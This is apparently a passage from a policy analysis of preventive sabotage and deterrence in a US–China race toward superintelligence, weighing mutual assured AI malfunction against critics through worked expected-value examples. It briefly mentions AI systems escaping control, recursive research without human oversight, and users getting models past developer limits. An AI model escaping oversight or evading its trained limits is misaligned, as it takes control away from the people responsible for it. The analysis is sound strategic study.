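| When the state carries it out | After the enemy attacks | Before the rival finishes its project |
| What the state gains by carrying it out | Very little, since the damage is already done | A delay to the project |
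| Whether it matters who did it | The victim has to know whom to retaliate against | The saboteur can stay anonymous |
| How long the arrangement should last | Indefinitely | Some years, until states have a more stable arrangement |

Carrying out the threat would be a preventive attack, because the state would be sabotaging an unfinished project. The original paper uses the phrase "preventive sabotage", but Hendrycks and Khoja call such sabotage preemption and compare it to American efforts against Iran's nuclear programme.

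A state that relies on nuclear deterrence promises not to use its weapons first, or at least hopes that it never has to. Under mutual assured AI malfunction, the state that makes the threat must strike first to carry it out. The proposal is therefore a way to manage preventive attacks, using the threat of small ones to make a large one unnecessary. If that fails, the threatening state has the same choice it would have had without the proposal, between sabotaging a nuclear-armed rival and accepting that rival's dominance.

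In one respect, the threat of sabotage is easier to believe than the threat of nuclear retaliation. Destroying an enemy's cities won't bring back a country's own, so strategists have long wondered whether a leader would give the order. But sabotage gives the attacker something it wants, a delay in its rival's progress. In the earlier example, a one-year delay was worth 40% as much as holding the whole prize for a year, which could easily justify a cyberattack that carried little risk of war.

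Hendrycks and Khoja also think a state's pursuit of total dominance through superintelligence could itself count as an act of war, which would make sabotage self-defence rather than aggression. Few governments see AI research that way today, but Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change. They point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

### How Hendrycks and Khoja restated the case

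In September 2025, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, answered several critics of the proposal. They argued that the regime can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined state from pursuing superintelligence, because it could push that state towards a safer method.

Suppose superintelligence is worth 10 to the leader, and that fully automated research would reach it in one year while research led by people would take four. With the same discount factor of 0.9 as before, the fast route is worth 9 and the slow one about 6.6, so the leader chooses the fast one. Now suppose a rival threatens sabotage that would stop the project for good, and that the chance of this happening is 60 per cent on the fast route and 10 per cent on the slow one. The fast route is then worth 3.6 and the slow one 5.9, so even a leader that would never give up on superintelligence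 would choose the slow one.

This approach uses the fear of attack to make takeoff more gradual. It works only if the rival can tell which route the leader has chosen, but the start of fully automated research may be almost invisible from outside. If the rival can't tell, it might sabotage both routes equally often, and the leader would have no reason to prefer the slow one.

Hendrycks and Khoja make an intelligence recursion the red line, and say that sabotage would clearly be warranted if a huge fleet of AIs were developing their own successors without people. A red line at "AGI" would be too vague to influence anyone, but they don't think a red line has to be exact. American generals have suggested that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons without saying how destructive it would have to be, and rivals still seem reluctant to test the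 threshold. States could make their red lines clearer by talking to each other. If talks failed, the first acts of sabotage would show the leading state that it had crossed one.

Hendrycks and Khoja also see deterrence as a first step toward agreements. If the United States and China both promised not to start a recursion, neither would trust the promise unless it could detect a violation and stop it. At first, each would have to rely on espionage to detect violations and sabotage to stop them. Later, the two countries could add inspections and chips that confirm their own location. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that governments will build such systems without a strong reason, and think the threat of sabotage could provide one.

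Mutual assured AI malfunction partly solves the commitment problem. The leading state can't bind itself to restraint, but if it leaves its data centres exposed, its rival can punish it for breaking its word. This protects the rival only as long as it can still do serious damage.

They are less clear about what should happen if a state ignores early sabotage, refuses inspections and puts its AI projects out of reach. They think other states would then have ample evidence of its hostile intentions and could justifiably consider "sober next steps". They don't name these steps, but most of the options left on the escalation ladder are physical attacks and broader hostilities.

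"Superintelligence Strategy", the original paper, ends more hopefully, with a scenario in which deterrence could hold long enough for AI to make countries richer and their relations less hostile. States might then supervise a slow recursion together, with little tolerance for risk and an agreement to share the benefits. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that he put the chance of AI ending in catastrophe at about 50 per cent, down from about 80 per cent some years earlier, and was glad that there was "more of a strategy now".

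## Whether threats of sabotage would deter

Within two weeks of the publication of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) criticized it in a RAND commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. They doubted that the threat of sabotage would stop a determined government and warned that it could start a war. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute followed in April with an essay, *Refining MAIM* (2025).

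Abecassis lists conditions for successful deterrence. The leader must be unable to make its bid for dominance without crossing a red line. The rival must be able to tell the leader beforehand where the line is and to see when the leader crosses it. The leader must believe that the rival is able and willing to carry out its threat. The threatened loss must outweigh the expected gain, and the leader must care about costs and benefits.

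### How likely the sabotage has to be

Deterrence may require a high chance of successful sabotage, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a successful bid for dominance is worth 10 to the leader, the status quo is worth 1, and a bid stopped by sabotage is worth −2. This scale differs from the one in the earlier examples of preventive war. If the rival has a chance q of stopping the bid, the bid is worth 10(1 − q) − 2q, or 10 − 12q. The leader does better with the status quo only if q is above 75 per cent.

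To stop the bid, the rival has to detect it in time and then sabotage it successfully. If it has an 80 per cent chance of doing each, q is only 64 per cent. The bid is then worth about 2.3, so the leader goes ahead. To deter the leader, the rival would need a chance of about 87 per cent at each step, which would be hard for spies and hackers to achieve.

If success is worth S, the status quo Q and a sabotaged bid F, the threat deters a bid when q, the probability that it would be sabotaged, is above (S − Q)/(S − F). The table changes one assumption at a time.

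| Change to the example | Chance of stopping the bid that the rival needs | Are 80% for detection and 80% for sabotage enough? |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 75% | No |
| Success is worth 30 | 91% | No |
| The status quo is worth 4 | 50% | Yes |
| A sabotaged bid is worth 1, the same as never trying | 100% | No |
| A sabotaged bid is worth −20 | 30% | Yes |
| Success carries a 20% risk that the AI escapes control, which is worth −10 | 63% | Yes, barely |

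The fourth row is close to an objection that Hendrycks and Khoja quote from Rehman and colleagues, that a state loses its AI project whether it gives the project up or a rival destroys it, so it might as well try. This is overstated, since a state that stops early saves the remaining money and avoids further attacks. But the threat can deter only through that difference, which may be small compared with what the state would gain by succeeding.

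The leader's attitude to risk also matters. Abecassis grants that a government might hold back at a lower chance of failure than the arithmetic requires because it dreads losing a huge investment. But he also thinks fear of domination could make leaders accept risks they would normally refuse, and that a government may let private companies keep racing to avoid spoiling its chances.

### Where the red line would be

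Hendrycks and Khoja would draw the line at fully autonomous AI research, not at research in which AI assists people. Abecassis objects that a leader can approach such a line in steps too small to justify an attack, a tactic known as salami slicing. Each model does slightly more of the research than the last, so a rival that tolerated the previous model has little reason to attack the new one.

The leader might not need to cross a line drawn at fully autonomous research. Suppose AI does its share of the research almost instantly, while people do the rest at their usual pace. Research then goes twice as fast if AI does half the work, and 20 times as fast if it does 95 per cent. Even at 95 per cent, the laboratory can truthfully say that people are still involved. A limited supply of chips for experiments would slow this research down, but it would slow fully autonomous research too.

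A rival could draw the line earlier, at the capabilities that make automated research possible. But AI capabilities tend to advance together, so a company that trains a model to be the best programmer will probably also get a better AI researcher, even if it doesn't want one. The line would then have to cover most frontier development, but the proposal is supposed to leave room for safer kinds of progress.

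Hendrycks and Khoja reply that red lines don't have to be precise. Laws use words like "reasonable" without defining them, and people still adjust their behaviour. Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO countries. Nobody has specified what a Russian jet would have to do to be shot down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that nothing would happen.

These comparisons don't quite fit, because a rival may not notice if a laboratory's AI does 95 per cent of the research one month and 96 per cent the next. When an aircraft enters a country's airspace, the uncertainty is mainly about the response. The same is true of American policy on Taiwan, which Abecassis uses to explain deterrence. The United States is deliberately vague about whether it would fight, but everyone would recognise an invasion.

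Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through a thousand small steps, and at different times in different fields. He sees this as a reason to worry less about a sudden bid for dominance. Such gradual progress also weakens the threat of sabotage, because a government would find it hard to justify risking war over any one step. Even if the last few steps mattered far more than those before them, as in the earlier example of finding submarines, rivals might not be able to tell them apart from the rest.

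### Noticing the bid in time

Arnold's objection in AI Frontiers, that neither side can reliably observe the other's progress, applies here too. Abecassis adds that even the developers may not know how capable their models are. They can't reliably predict how good their next model will be at finding software vulnerabilities, and a finished model can improve a great deal with further training or better tools. An accurate intelligence report of what the developers believe could therefore still mislead a rival.

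He also argues that the proposal is circular. The threat of sabotage is supposed to give a state leverage to demand inspections, but the state may need those inspections to monitor the red line, and it can't make a convincing threat about a line it can't monitor. It could avoid this problem by threatening targets that are easier to find, such as ordinary data centres or ones unrelated to AI, until the leader let inspectors in. Abecassis regards this as a kind of blackmail that states would have reason to resist.

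Hendrycks and Khoja would begin with espionage and add inspections later. This seems workable while security at AI laboratories is poor, and they describe security at most laboratories as remarkably lax. But Barnett and Scher point out in their "Threat of Sabotage" scenario that security has to be strong enough to keep out criminals and terrorists, yet weak enough for a foreign government to watch the project and interfere with it. A company that improved its defences against criminals and terrorists would probably also make espionage harder for foreign governments.

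### Sabotage that only delays

A state can deter by denial, convincing its opponent that an act would fail, as when it sends weapons to a vulnerable ally. It can also deter by punishment, convincing the opponent that even a successful act would leave it worse off, as when it threatens an aggressor with sanctions. Sabotage of an AI project is mostly denial. Abecassis notes that denial is usually the more stable kind of deterrence, but it may not deter a highly motivated state unless it makes failure nearly certain.

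He doubts that sabotage can do that. Companies track a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and could return to the last good copy. Even Stuxnet probably affected only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. A similar attack on chips would have to work on different kinds of hardware run by different companies, which could limit the damage by turning off the power. As for physical attacks, Mazarr says that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

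Abecassis also draws on two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, in which the American and Chinese sides have commonly sabotaged each other's projects, slowing both but stopping neither. He had not yet seen espionage, cyberwarfare or even kinetic strikes halt AI development, though he calls the sample limited. The results depend on how much damage the people running an exercise think sabotage would do, so they are better evidence of what those people expect than of what would happen.

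A leader that can repair the damage can try again. Suppose each attempt takes a year, the leader loses 2 whenever the rival stops it, and next year counts for 0.9 times as much as this one. To deter the leader, the rival now needs an 81 per cent chance of stopping each attempt, up from 75. Even with a 90 per cent chance each time, it would have only a 59 per cent chance of stopping five attempts in a row. Barnett and Scher add that the rival may run out of methods, because a victim that understands one attack can defend against the next.

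Hendrycks and Khoja's partial answer is that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI chips for months or years, though doing so to an American project would probably mean blockading or attacking Taiwan.

Sabotage might also work without delaying the research. Delaney suggests that China could plant malicious code in an American training run, or claim to have done so. American commanders might then be afraid to use the model, which would make it much harder to turn a lead in AI into military power. An unsigned reply below Wildeford and Delaney's article suggests that stealing a model is also a kind of sabotage, because it narrows the gap between the two states. But theft would not help a rival that feared the model would escape control, since two countries would then have it.

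### Whether the rival would carry out the threat

The leading country can also threaten the saboteur. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, say the American nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China would have to consider this before attacking an American AI project, and a missile strike would be riskier still than a cyberattack. Chinese leaders might decide that possible American dominance was less bad than possible nuclear war.

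Hendrycks and Khoja use the same American policy to argue that vague threats can deter, since nobody has taken down the American power grid. But if the policy protects the grid, it should also give some protection to the power plants that supply data centres, and Hendrycks considers those plants one of the best targets for sabotage. The example supports deterrence in general, so it supports the leader's threats to retaliate for sabotage as much as the rival's threats to carry it out.

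The threat is weaker if the leader also doubts that the rival would dare to act. Suppose the leader sees an 80 per cent chance each that the rival would detect the bid, that it would dare to act, and that the sabotage would work. The combined chance is then 51 per cent. If the three chances were equal, each would have to be about 91 per cent, for a combined chance of about 75 per cent, for the threat to deter.

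Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence work and argue that sabotage lacks four of them: a clear red line, warning of an attack, certainty about who is responsible, and a shared understanding of the rules. They are uncertain about the other three. Hendrycks and Khoja think this is the wrong standard because sabotage, unlike nuclear retaliation, doesn't have to survive a first strike. They have a point about retaliation, but the leader still needs to know what will provoke sabotage, and the rival still needs warning of the leader's bid for decisive AI.

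The proposal relies mainly on an escalation ladder to answer doubts that a rival would dare to carry out its threats. But the leader can easily believe the rival would take the mild steps and still have little to fear from them, and the rival might not dare to take the severe steps that would hurt.

A rival might also run out of options milder than missile strikes sooner than the proposal assumes. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) expect governments to protect AI projects better as the stakes rise, with help from AI itself. If covert sabotage and cyberattacks stopped working, a rival could threaten only missile strikes, which they consider dangerously unstable. They also note that few cyberattacks have done severe damage, even in wars between countries with strong cyber forces.

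Earlier, permanently stopping a leader's bid was valued at 4 years of the whole prize to the rival, and nuclear war at a loss of 1,000 years of it. On those numbers, a missile strike certain to stop the bid for good would be worthwhile only if the risk of nuclear war were below 0.4 per cent. A strike on a nuclear power's most important data centres could easily carry a higher risk, and it would probably only delay the bid. A leader that made this calculation might conclude that the rival was bluffing.

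It is less clear whether sabotage can deter if the leader can't identify the attacker. Wildeford and Delaney worry that advanced AI could imitate another country's code and methods, leaving nobody able to tell who carried out an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage can deter anyway, because the leader loses its project no matter who was responsible. Anonymity may even help, since the rival is more likely to act if it doesn't expect retaliation. But a leader that doesn't know who attacked it doesn't know whom to negotiate with, and it may blame the wrong country, as in the earlier case of Russian sabotage.

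### Whether holding back pays

A threat works only if its target expects to be better off complying. The example so far assumes that a leader that gives up its bid keeps the status quo. But the leader may fear that its rival will use the time to make its own bid.

Suppose the leader values domination by the rival at −10 and thinks holding back carries a 10 per cent chance of it. Holding back is then worth −0.1 instead of 1, and the rival needs an 84 per cent chance of stopping the leader's bid to deter it. If the leader puts the chance of domination at 20 per cent, the rival needs 93 per cent. If the leader puts it above 27 per cent, no threat of this kind can deter, because the leader would rather make a bid that was certain to fail than hold back.

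It helps if both states can sabotage each other, because a leading state that is confident it could stop its rival's bid has less to fear from holding back. Delaney also argues that if China were worried enough to sabotage American projects, it would probably agree to limit its own in return for an American slowdown. If China sabotaged American projects while racing ahead itself, he expects the United States would probably escalate.

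The two governments would still have to believe each other. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the governments might have trouble verifying a slowdown, and that the United States might mistake a serious Chinese threat for a bluff. Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" without acting on them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that governments have to accept the logic of the deterrence regime before it can restrain them. If American leaders don't think superintelligence would threaten China's survival, they won't expect China to risk war over it, and they will see Chinese sabotage as unprovoked aggression.

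The United States might also reject the bargain. Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative in which it would commit in advance to massive retaliation for any sabotage, harden its AI projects and make them hard to observe. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than mutual sabotage without good coordination. American politicians might prefer it because negotiating under threat could look like giving in to blackmail.

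### Whether an uncertain threat still slows the leader

Hendrycks and Khoja think that even a threat too weak to stop a bid would make the leader spend money and effort protecting its project. It might also push the leader towards a safer method. In the earlier example of a fast and a slow route to superintelligence, the slow route became the better choice when the risk of sabotage was 60 per cent on the fast route and 10 per cent on the slow one.

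But the slow route takes four years and the fast one takes one, so a project on the slow route is exposed to sabotage for four times as long. For the total risks to be 60 and 10 per cent, the monthly risk would have to be about 7 per cent on the fast route and 0.2 per cent on the slow one. The rival would have to be more than 30 times as likely to sabotage the fast project in any given month, which would require good intelligence and a lot of restraint. If the rival attacked the slow project even a tenth as often as the fast one, the slow project's total risk over four years would be about 30 per cent, and the leader would have much less reason to choose it.

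Protecting a project would take time, but it would also make the project harder to stop. Suppose building defences takes a year and reduces the rival's chance of stopping the bid from 64 per cent to 40 per cent. The bid is then worth 5.2, or about 4.7 after discounting for the year's delay, compared with 2.3 without the defences, so the leader builds them. The threat slows the bid by a year, as Hendrycks and Khoja say it would, but the defences raise its chance of success from 36 to 60 per cent.

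Delaney's estimate leaves some room for their view. He gives about a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down if China expected to lose its power and attacked American projects to prevent that. Multiplying this by his two earlier estimates, of 70 and 60 per cent, gives about 25 per cent, which he describes as the chance that the whole dynamic slows AI by at least six months. But his second estimate already includes a six-month delay, so the chance of such a delay should be at least 42 per cent on his own numbers. The 25 per cent figure is closer to the chance that the United States gives up on building superintelligence alone.

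### Early strikes and hidden projects

If the leader is building defences, the rival may have to act before they are finished. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the leader is making a bid, and that sabotage would work 80 per cent of the time. An attack now has a 24 per cent chance of stopping a bid. In six months the rival expects the chance of a bid to be 60 per cent, but by then the leader will have moved its work to better-protected sites, where sabotage would work only 30 per cent of the time. The chance of stopping a bid would then be only 18 per cent. A rival that has decided to attack at some point should do it now, even though there is a 70 per cent chance that the leader isn't making a bid.

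Mazarr recalls in his later essay that Rehman and colleagues warned of premature attacks and "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". He thinks the proposal reverses the logic of the Cold War, when deterrence was stable because neither side could gain by striking first.

Hendrycks and Khoja respond as they did to Arnold, that the danger comes from the race itself. They are right that a rival could attack even if no one had proposed a doctrine. But a government that announces it will sabotage certain projects gives their owners a new reason to hide them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a scenario in which the leader in the race starts to conceal its most advanced work. Its rival wrongly concludes that the work is taking place in a particular data centre and fires missiles at that data centre to keep its threat believable.

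The proposal also asks states not to harden their projects. But in the example above, the leader more than doubled the value of its bid by spending a year on defences. It would need a strong reason to leave its data centres exposed, such as confidence that its rival was doing the same. The two sides would also have to agree on what counted as hardening, because a laboratory that protects its model from criminals or its buildings from drones also makes sabotage harder.

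### When there is less time to respond

Whether the threat deters the leader depends on the length of the final stage. Suppose the rival has a 20 per cent chance each month of detecting a bid, needs two months to prepare its response, and then has a 90 per cent chance of stopping the project. If the bid takes a year, the rival has ten months to detect it in time, and its chance of stopping it is about 80 per cent. That is enough to deter the leader in the original example. If the bid takes six months, the chance falls to 53 per cent, and the leader goes ahead. If the rival's capabilities stay the same, the threat stops working when the bid takes less than about ten months.

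The threat of sabotage would also encourage the leader to hurry. In this example, a careful bid that takes a year is worth about 0.4 to the leader, less than the status quo, but a rushed one that takes six months is worth 3.6. The threat would therefore deter a careful bid but not a rushed one. Mazarr describes an even greater reward for speed, because a state that reached superintelligence before its rival attacked could use it to prevent the attack.

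Hendrycks and Khoja take Abecassis to mean that a recursion might take only days or weeks, and reply that most projections give months to years. In the example, two years would be enough time and six months would not, so "months to years" includes both success and failure. If a recursion turns out to be too close to superintelligence, they would use inspections to enforce earlier red lines with a wider safety margin. This would work only if the inspections were already in place.

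Barnett and Scher use the term "breakout time" for the time a country needs to advance secretly beyond the permitted level of AI. Other countries have to detect the breakout and respond before that time runs out. Barnett and Scher suggest lengthening it by dismantling data centres and chip plants, much as the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty led navies to destroy ships. But once AI systems can do AI research by themselves, breakout might be quick even with few chips. Countries might then have to delete those systems, which would be hard to verify because a state could keep a copy of a model on a hard drive.

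Abecassis would put the red lines much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Outsiders can monitor these more easily, and a violation would leave more time to respond. But such limits would hold back advanced AI altogether, including its benefits, instead of deterring only the most dangerous projects. This differs greatly from the original proposal, under which countries would keep competing.

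He also asks why states aren't already threatening or sabotaging each other's AI projects, apart from export controls. One likely reason is that few governments yet believe the danger is close enough to justify such action. In a gradual takeoff, more governments would probably come to believe this as AI systems took over more of the research. But that automation would also shorten the time left to respond, so a government might become willing to enforce a red line only when it was too late for the threat to work.

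## Ways to weaken the motive to attack

Threats of sabotage are meant to restrain the leader, while other proposals are meant to make its rivals less inclined to attack. Karl Mueller's 2025 essay for Perry World House sorts these other proposals into three strategies. A state can make an attack likely to fail, make it too harmful to the attacker, or make peace more attractive.

It is hard to tell whether such measures work, because a rival that hasn't attacked may never have intended to, or may be waiting until the danger seems imminent, as in Bas and Coe's model. Less direct evidence is therefore more useful, such as how quickly a laboratory recovers from a simulated attack.

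### Mueller's three strategies

A state can make attacks fail by defending, hiding or hardening its AI projects, or by building spare capacity. It pays for these measures in advance, whether or not anyone attacks. AI projects also have many weak points, including power supplies, chip plants, software and staff, and an attacker can target whichever remain unprotected.

Poor odds may not deter an attacker who has almost nothing to lose by trying. In the earlier example, delaying the leader by three months was worth about 0.1 to the rival. A hacking attempt with a one-in-20 chance of causing that delay is worth 0.005, which would justify a one-in-200,000 risk of nuclear war. The best test of a defence is to have a friendly team attack it without warning and see how long the laboratory takes to resume work. Mueller recommends such exercises because the most serious weaknesses may not be the obvious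 ones.

Threatening retaliation may be cheaper than defence. But Mueller thinks a threat to damage the attacker's own AI projects would be too weak, because a state that is losing the race might gladly sacrifice its projects to destroy the leader's. The leader therefore has to threaten something worse, and the rival may not believe it. Nuclear weapons probably deter a large missile attack, but not every small act of sabotage, and nobody knows exactly where the threshold lies. Mueller notes that a state could make an attack more likely to escalate by placing its data centres near civilians. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend placing them away from civilians, because they want sabotage to be a believable threat.

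Retaliation also requires knowing who attacked. Nobody could bomb American data centres anonymously, but a state that corrupts a training run may expect to stay hidden and so have little fear of retaliation. Attacks small enough to hide may also do less damage. Mueller considers better attribution methods clearly worth having, since they make sabotage riskier without threatening anyone. Investigators could test their methods on staged attacks in which one team imitates another country's techniques.

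Mueller's third strategy is reassurance. A government deciding whether to attack compares war with the peace it expects, and Japan attacked in 1941 partly because the peace it expected looked so bad. The United States could let American and Chinese companies develop AI together, or run a project with allies who might moderate its behaviour. Mueller thinks benefits work best if they continue only as long as both sides behave well. He also warns that reputations change slowly and that people abroad tend to notice whatever confirms their suspicions. The strategies can also conflict, because a state can't fully protect its data centres while leaving them exposed to reassure its rival.

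### Making a promise of restraint believable

Premise 1 is that the leader can't credibly promise not to exploit its lead. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines ways the United States could show that it would not threaten other countries' survival even if it gained a decisive strategic advantage. The United States could keep this promise and still drive a hard bargain over trade or Taiwan, and in Fearon's model the prospect of that can be reason enough to attack. But states will risk far more to survive than to get better terms of trade, so the promise addresses the most dangerous fear.

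The promise doesn't have to convince a rival completely. China may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would use one to destroy China's independence. If China thinks each of these is 70 per cent likely, the chance of all three, and so of disaster, is 34 per cent. In the earlier example, stopping the leader forever was worth 4 to the rival, and a strike with a one-in-a-thousand risk of nuclear war had an expected loss of 1. A strike that would certainly stop the leader is then worthwhile if the chance of disaster is above 25 per cent. If American reassurance lowers China's last estimate from 70 to 50 per cent, the chance of disaster falls to 24.5 per cent and the strike is no longer worthwhile.

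A leader can't show good intentions by spending money. One that secretly plans to dominate its rivals gains even more from avoiding an attack than a peaceful one does, so it would be willing to spend at least as much. In Patell and Guest's basic model, a leader's promise not to dominate its rivals holds only if the leader would lose at least as much by breaking it as it would gain from dominance.

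Concern for its reputation probably wouldn't be enough to make the United States keep a promise to China once it had decisive AI. American voters may not punish a president for breaking the promise, and other governments may no longer be able to. The people in charge can also change, and even those who mean well now might think differently once they had overwhelming power.

Diplomacy has the same weakness, since a government can give private assurances whether or not it means them. The two sides can still use it to negotiate stronger commitments, and regular meetings can show whether American aims are changing.

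The United States could also limit what its AI systems will do. A model specification, the document that sets out how a developer wants its system to behave, could include respect for other countries' sovereignty. But users can often get models to do things their developers tried to prevent, and anyone who has the weights can cheaply remove limits that were trained in. China would also have to be sure that the United States had no secret model without the limits. Even a model that refused to design weapons might make scientific discoveries that people could turn into weapons. Special chips might enforce some limits, but they could take several years to develop.

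Institutional checks could make it harder for a president to act alone. Congress could require consultation before any first strike, but it would have to word the law carefully. A 2014 bill that never passed covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, so it might have missed an AI-led attack that involved no soldiers and ended within a day. Covert action is another gap, because in extraordinary circumstances a president can notify only eight congressional leaders. Patell and Guest also suggest more oversight of secret weapons programmes, though they warn that new rules for AI weapons could lead rivals to think such weapons were close.

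Their more speculative ideas would impose larger penalties for breaking a promise. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If the United States broke its promise, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. But at the growth rate assumed earlier, the United States could replace a third of its chips in about four months. It might also take the chips back by force, though it would have to do so at the same moment it attacked its rival.

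Another idea is to build weapons that can fire only after an enemy attack. Such a weapon has to detect whether an attack has happened, and both sides would have reason to feed it false signals. A weapon that can't work inside the rival's territory would be easier to build, because it only has to track its own location. A third idea is to make important American systems shut down automatically after a first strike. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran worked a little like this, because United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted.

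| Measure | Cost of breaking the promise | What a rival could check | What would show that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplomatic assurances | Some damage to reputation | What officials say, but not what they intend | The rival's intelligence reports become less alarmed about the leader's aims |
| Sovereignty rules in AI systems | Small, since the developer can retrain the model | The published rules, but not whether a secret model lacks them | Independent testers can't get the model to break the rules, even after retraining it |
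| Limits on a president's war powers | Political trouble at home | The law and whether presidents obey it | A president asks Congress before a strike that earlier presidents would have ordered alone |
| Chips held abroad | Loss of the chips | Their number and location | The host shuts them down in a test and the owner can't stop it |
| Weapons that can't fire first | Not applicable, if the limit holds | The design, if the owner allows inspections | The rival's engineers try to make one fire first and fail |

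Patell and Guest think that no single near-term measure would be enough but that several together might be. They don't claim that restraint is the best way to prevent war. If China were certain that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and use it to destroy China's independence, these measures probably wouldn't fully reassure it.

### Making a strike less useful and a lead less frightening

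RAND's AGI Rideout strategy mostly addresses premises 4 and 5, that the rival believes the lead will be decisive and that an attack would work. Frelinger and Mueller propose making the American AI industry more resilient and developing counters to rivals' AI-enabled weapons as those weapons evolve. They want the United States to avoid disaster however AGI arrives, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

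Resilience would make an attack on the United States less useful. Countermeasures would also give the United States less reason to attack China, because a country that can cope with its rival's AGI has less need to prevent it. This could matter a great deal if Burdette and Demelash are right that the leading country is more likely to attack. But American countermeasures would do little to calm Chinese fears of American AGI, so China would need a similar strategy. Countermeasures that threatened China's nuclear forces could make those fears worse.

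Resilience helps more if the leader spreads its computing power across many smaller sites. A leader whose capacity doubles every ten months, as assumed earlier, would need just over three months to replace a site that held a quarter of its capacity, but only about three weeks to replace one that held a twentieth. Smaller sites would make very large training runs harder, however, and companies may be unwilling to use them if they don't expect an attack. The best evidence for this strategy would be a company losing a large site and resuming its work elsewhere within weeks.

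Mazarr proposes a broader arrangement that he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also learn as much as possible about foreign AI, keep up in AI development, and protect its society against AI-enabled attacks and accidents. It would need to be able to retaliate, so that no attacker could expect a strike to go unpunished.

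Mazarr's proposal depends on his view that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps, so that terrorists using AI or systems escaping control would be larger dangers than a sudden bid for dominance. But leaders could still come to fear one particular step, and he accepts that a clear threshold on the way to superintelligence could change how both governments behave.

Mazarr proposes that the United States see as much as possible of China's AI while hiding and dispersing parts of its own. But if both countries did this, each would see less of the other and might assume the worst. Each would also have to keep up with the other, which could look much like a race.

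A promise not to attack would be more credible if both sides stopped preparing attacks. In 2024 American agencies warned that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed hacking group, had broken into American infrastructure, apparently to be able to disrupt it in a crisis. If intrusions like this continued after a promise, there would be little reason to trust it.

A rival may strike before the leader finishes building its defences, so both sides would be safer if they made promises and exchanged information first, then strengthened their defences at a similar pace.

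### Limits that a rival can check

Premise 2 is that the shift in power is too large and fast for concessions to make up for it, and premise 3 is that the rival can see it coming. A verified limit on computing power would address premise 2 by slowing the shift, and in the earlier examples a slower shift weakened the rival's motive to attack. Inspections would make progress more visible, but a rival that learns it has time is less likely to panic.

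Miles Brundage, in the Perry World House collection, argues that advanced chips are a good place to start because only a few companies make them, in very expensive factories. But knowing where the chips are isn't enough, because one country may secretly control a data centre in another, and outsiders can't easily tell what the chips are being used for.

Each country could account for how it uses its chips, so that inspectors can estimate how much computing power remains unexplained. Suppose a country has computing power equal to 4 million Nvidia H100 chips, and a dangerous training run needs 100,000. Accounting for 95 per cent would leave enough for two such runs. Inspectors would have to account for more than 97.5 per cent to rule out even one, and more than 98.75 per cent if the country's total doubled. A government could test whether inspectors can do this by inviting them in and secretly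 hiding some chips.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control and contrast it with nuclear power. Inspectors can visit a nuclear power station without learning much about the country's army, because the nuclear industry is fairly separate from the rest of the economy. To check an AI system, they might need to see its algorithms, its training data and how the state uses it, because they would learn little from its outward appearance. For example, a drone network that monitors farms could switch to finding enemy troops with few changes.

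Vaynman and Volpe would therefore make AI's military uses easier to recognise rather than try to limit AI itself. Governments can sometimes do this by choice. In the early 1960s, American and Soviet long-range missiles and space rockets looked much alike. By the 1970s, the armed forces had put missiles in hardened underground silos, while space agencies kept launching large liquid-fuelled rockets from above ground, so outsiders could tell them apart.

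One proposal is an "AI cartel", in which the leading states and companies would agree on standards for military AI. Military systems might carry a digital watermark, run on separate chips and networks, and keep a record of their reasoning that people could check. Members would share military AI only with countries that followed the rules, much as the countries in the Nuclear Suppliers Group restrict sales of nuclear technology. Companies might join to win government contracts or keep access to valuable markets.

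The cartel would probably do more to prevent small crises than to prevent a war over decisive AI. Vaynman and Volpe assume that the major powers will reach each important stage of AI at about the same time and notice each other's breakthroughs fairly quickly. If those assumptions are right, there is less reason to fear a sudden shift in power even without a cartel. If they are wrong, the most dangerous system might be a general model doing research in a company's laboratory, and watermarks on weapons such as drones would give rivals no information about it.

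Inspectors could test the cartel's standards by trying to pick out the military systems from an unlabelled set. If a major member broke the rules and the others cut it off, that would be stronger evidence.

### Enforcing the limits

An agreement to halt AI development raises the question of what the other states will do if one breaks it. Barnett and Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical and legal means to monitor AI projects, enforce restrictions on them if necessary, and stop dangerous development everywhere. They rate the risk of war as low if this leads to an agreed worldwide halt and medium if governments continue to regulate AI lightly, but they describe the plan as difficult to implement. The risk could well be low while every state complied, but it would rise sharply if a nuclear-armed state restarted its AI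 projects.

Brundage would begin with milder penalties, such as cutting off chip exports, switching off chips remotely, or imposing tariffs and embargoes. In extreme cases, a coalition of states that kept the rules would threaten military action. His examples include AI that helps spread weapons of mass destruction and AI that does dangerous research without human oversight.

He distinguishes this from a preemptive strike because it would enforce clear rules that a state had broken, while preemptive strikes become more likely partly because such rules are missing. Under clear rules, a state would know beforehand what could lead to an attack, and other countries might support the strike. But by Levy's definition, the strike would still be preventive if its purpose was to stop a shift in power.

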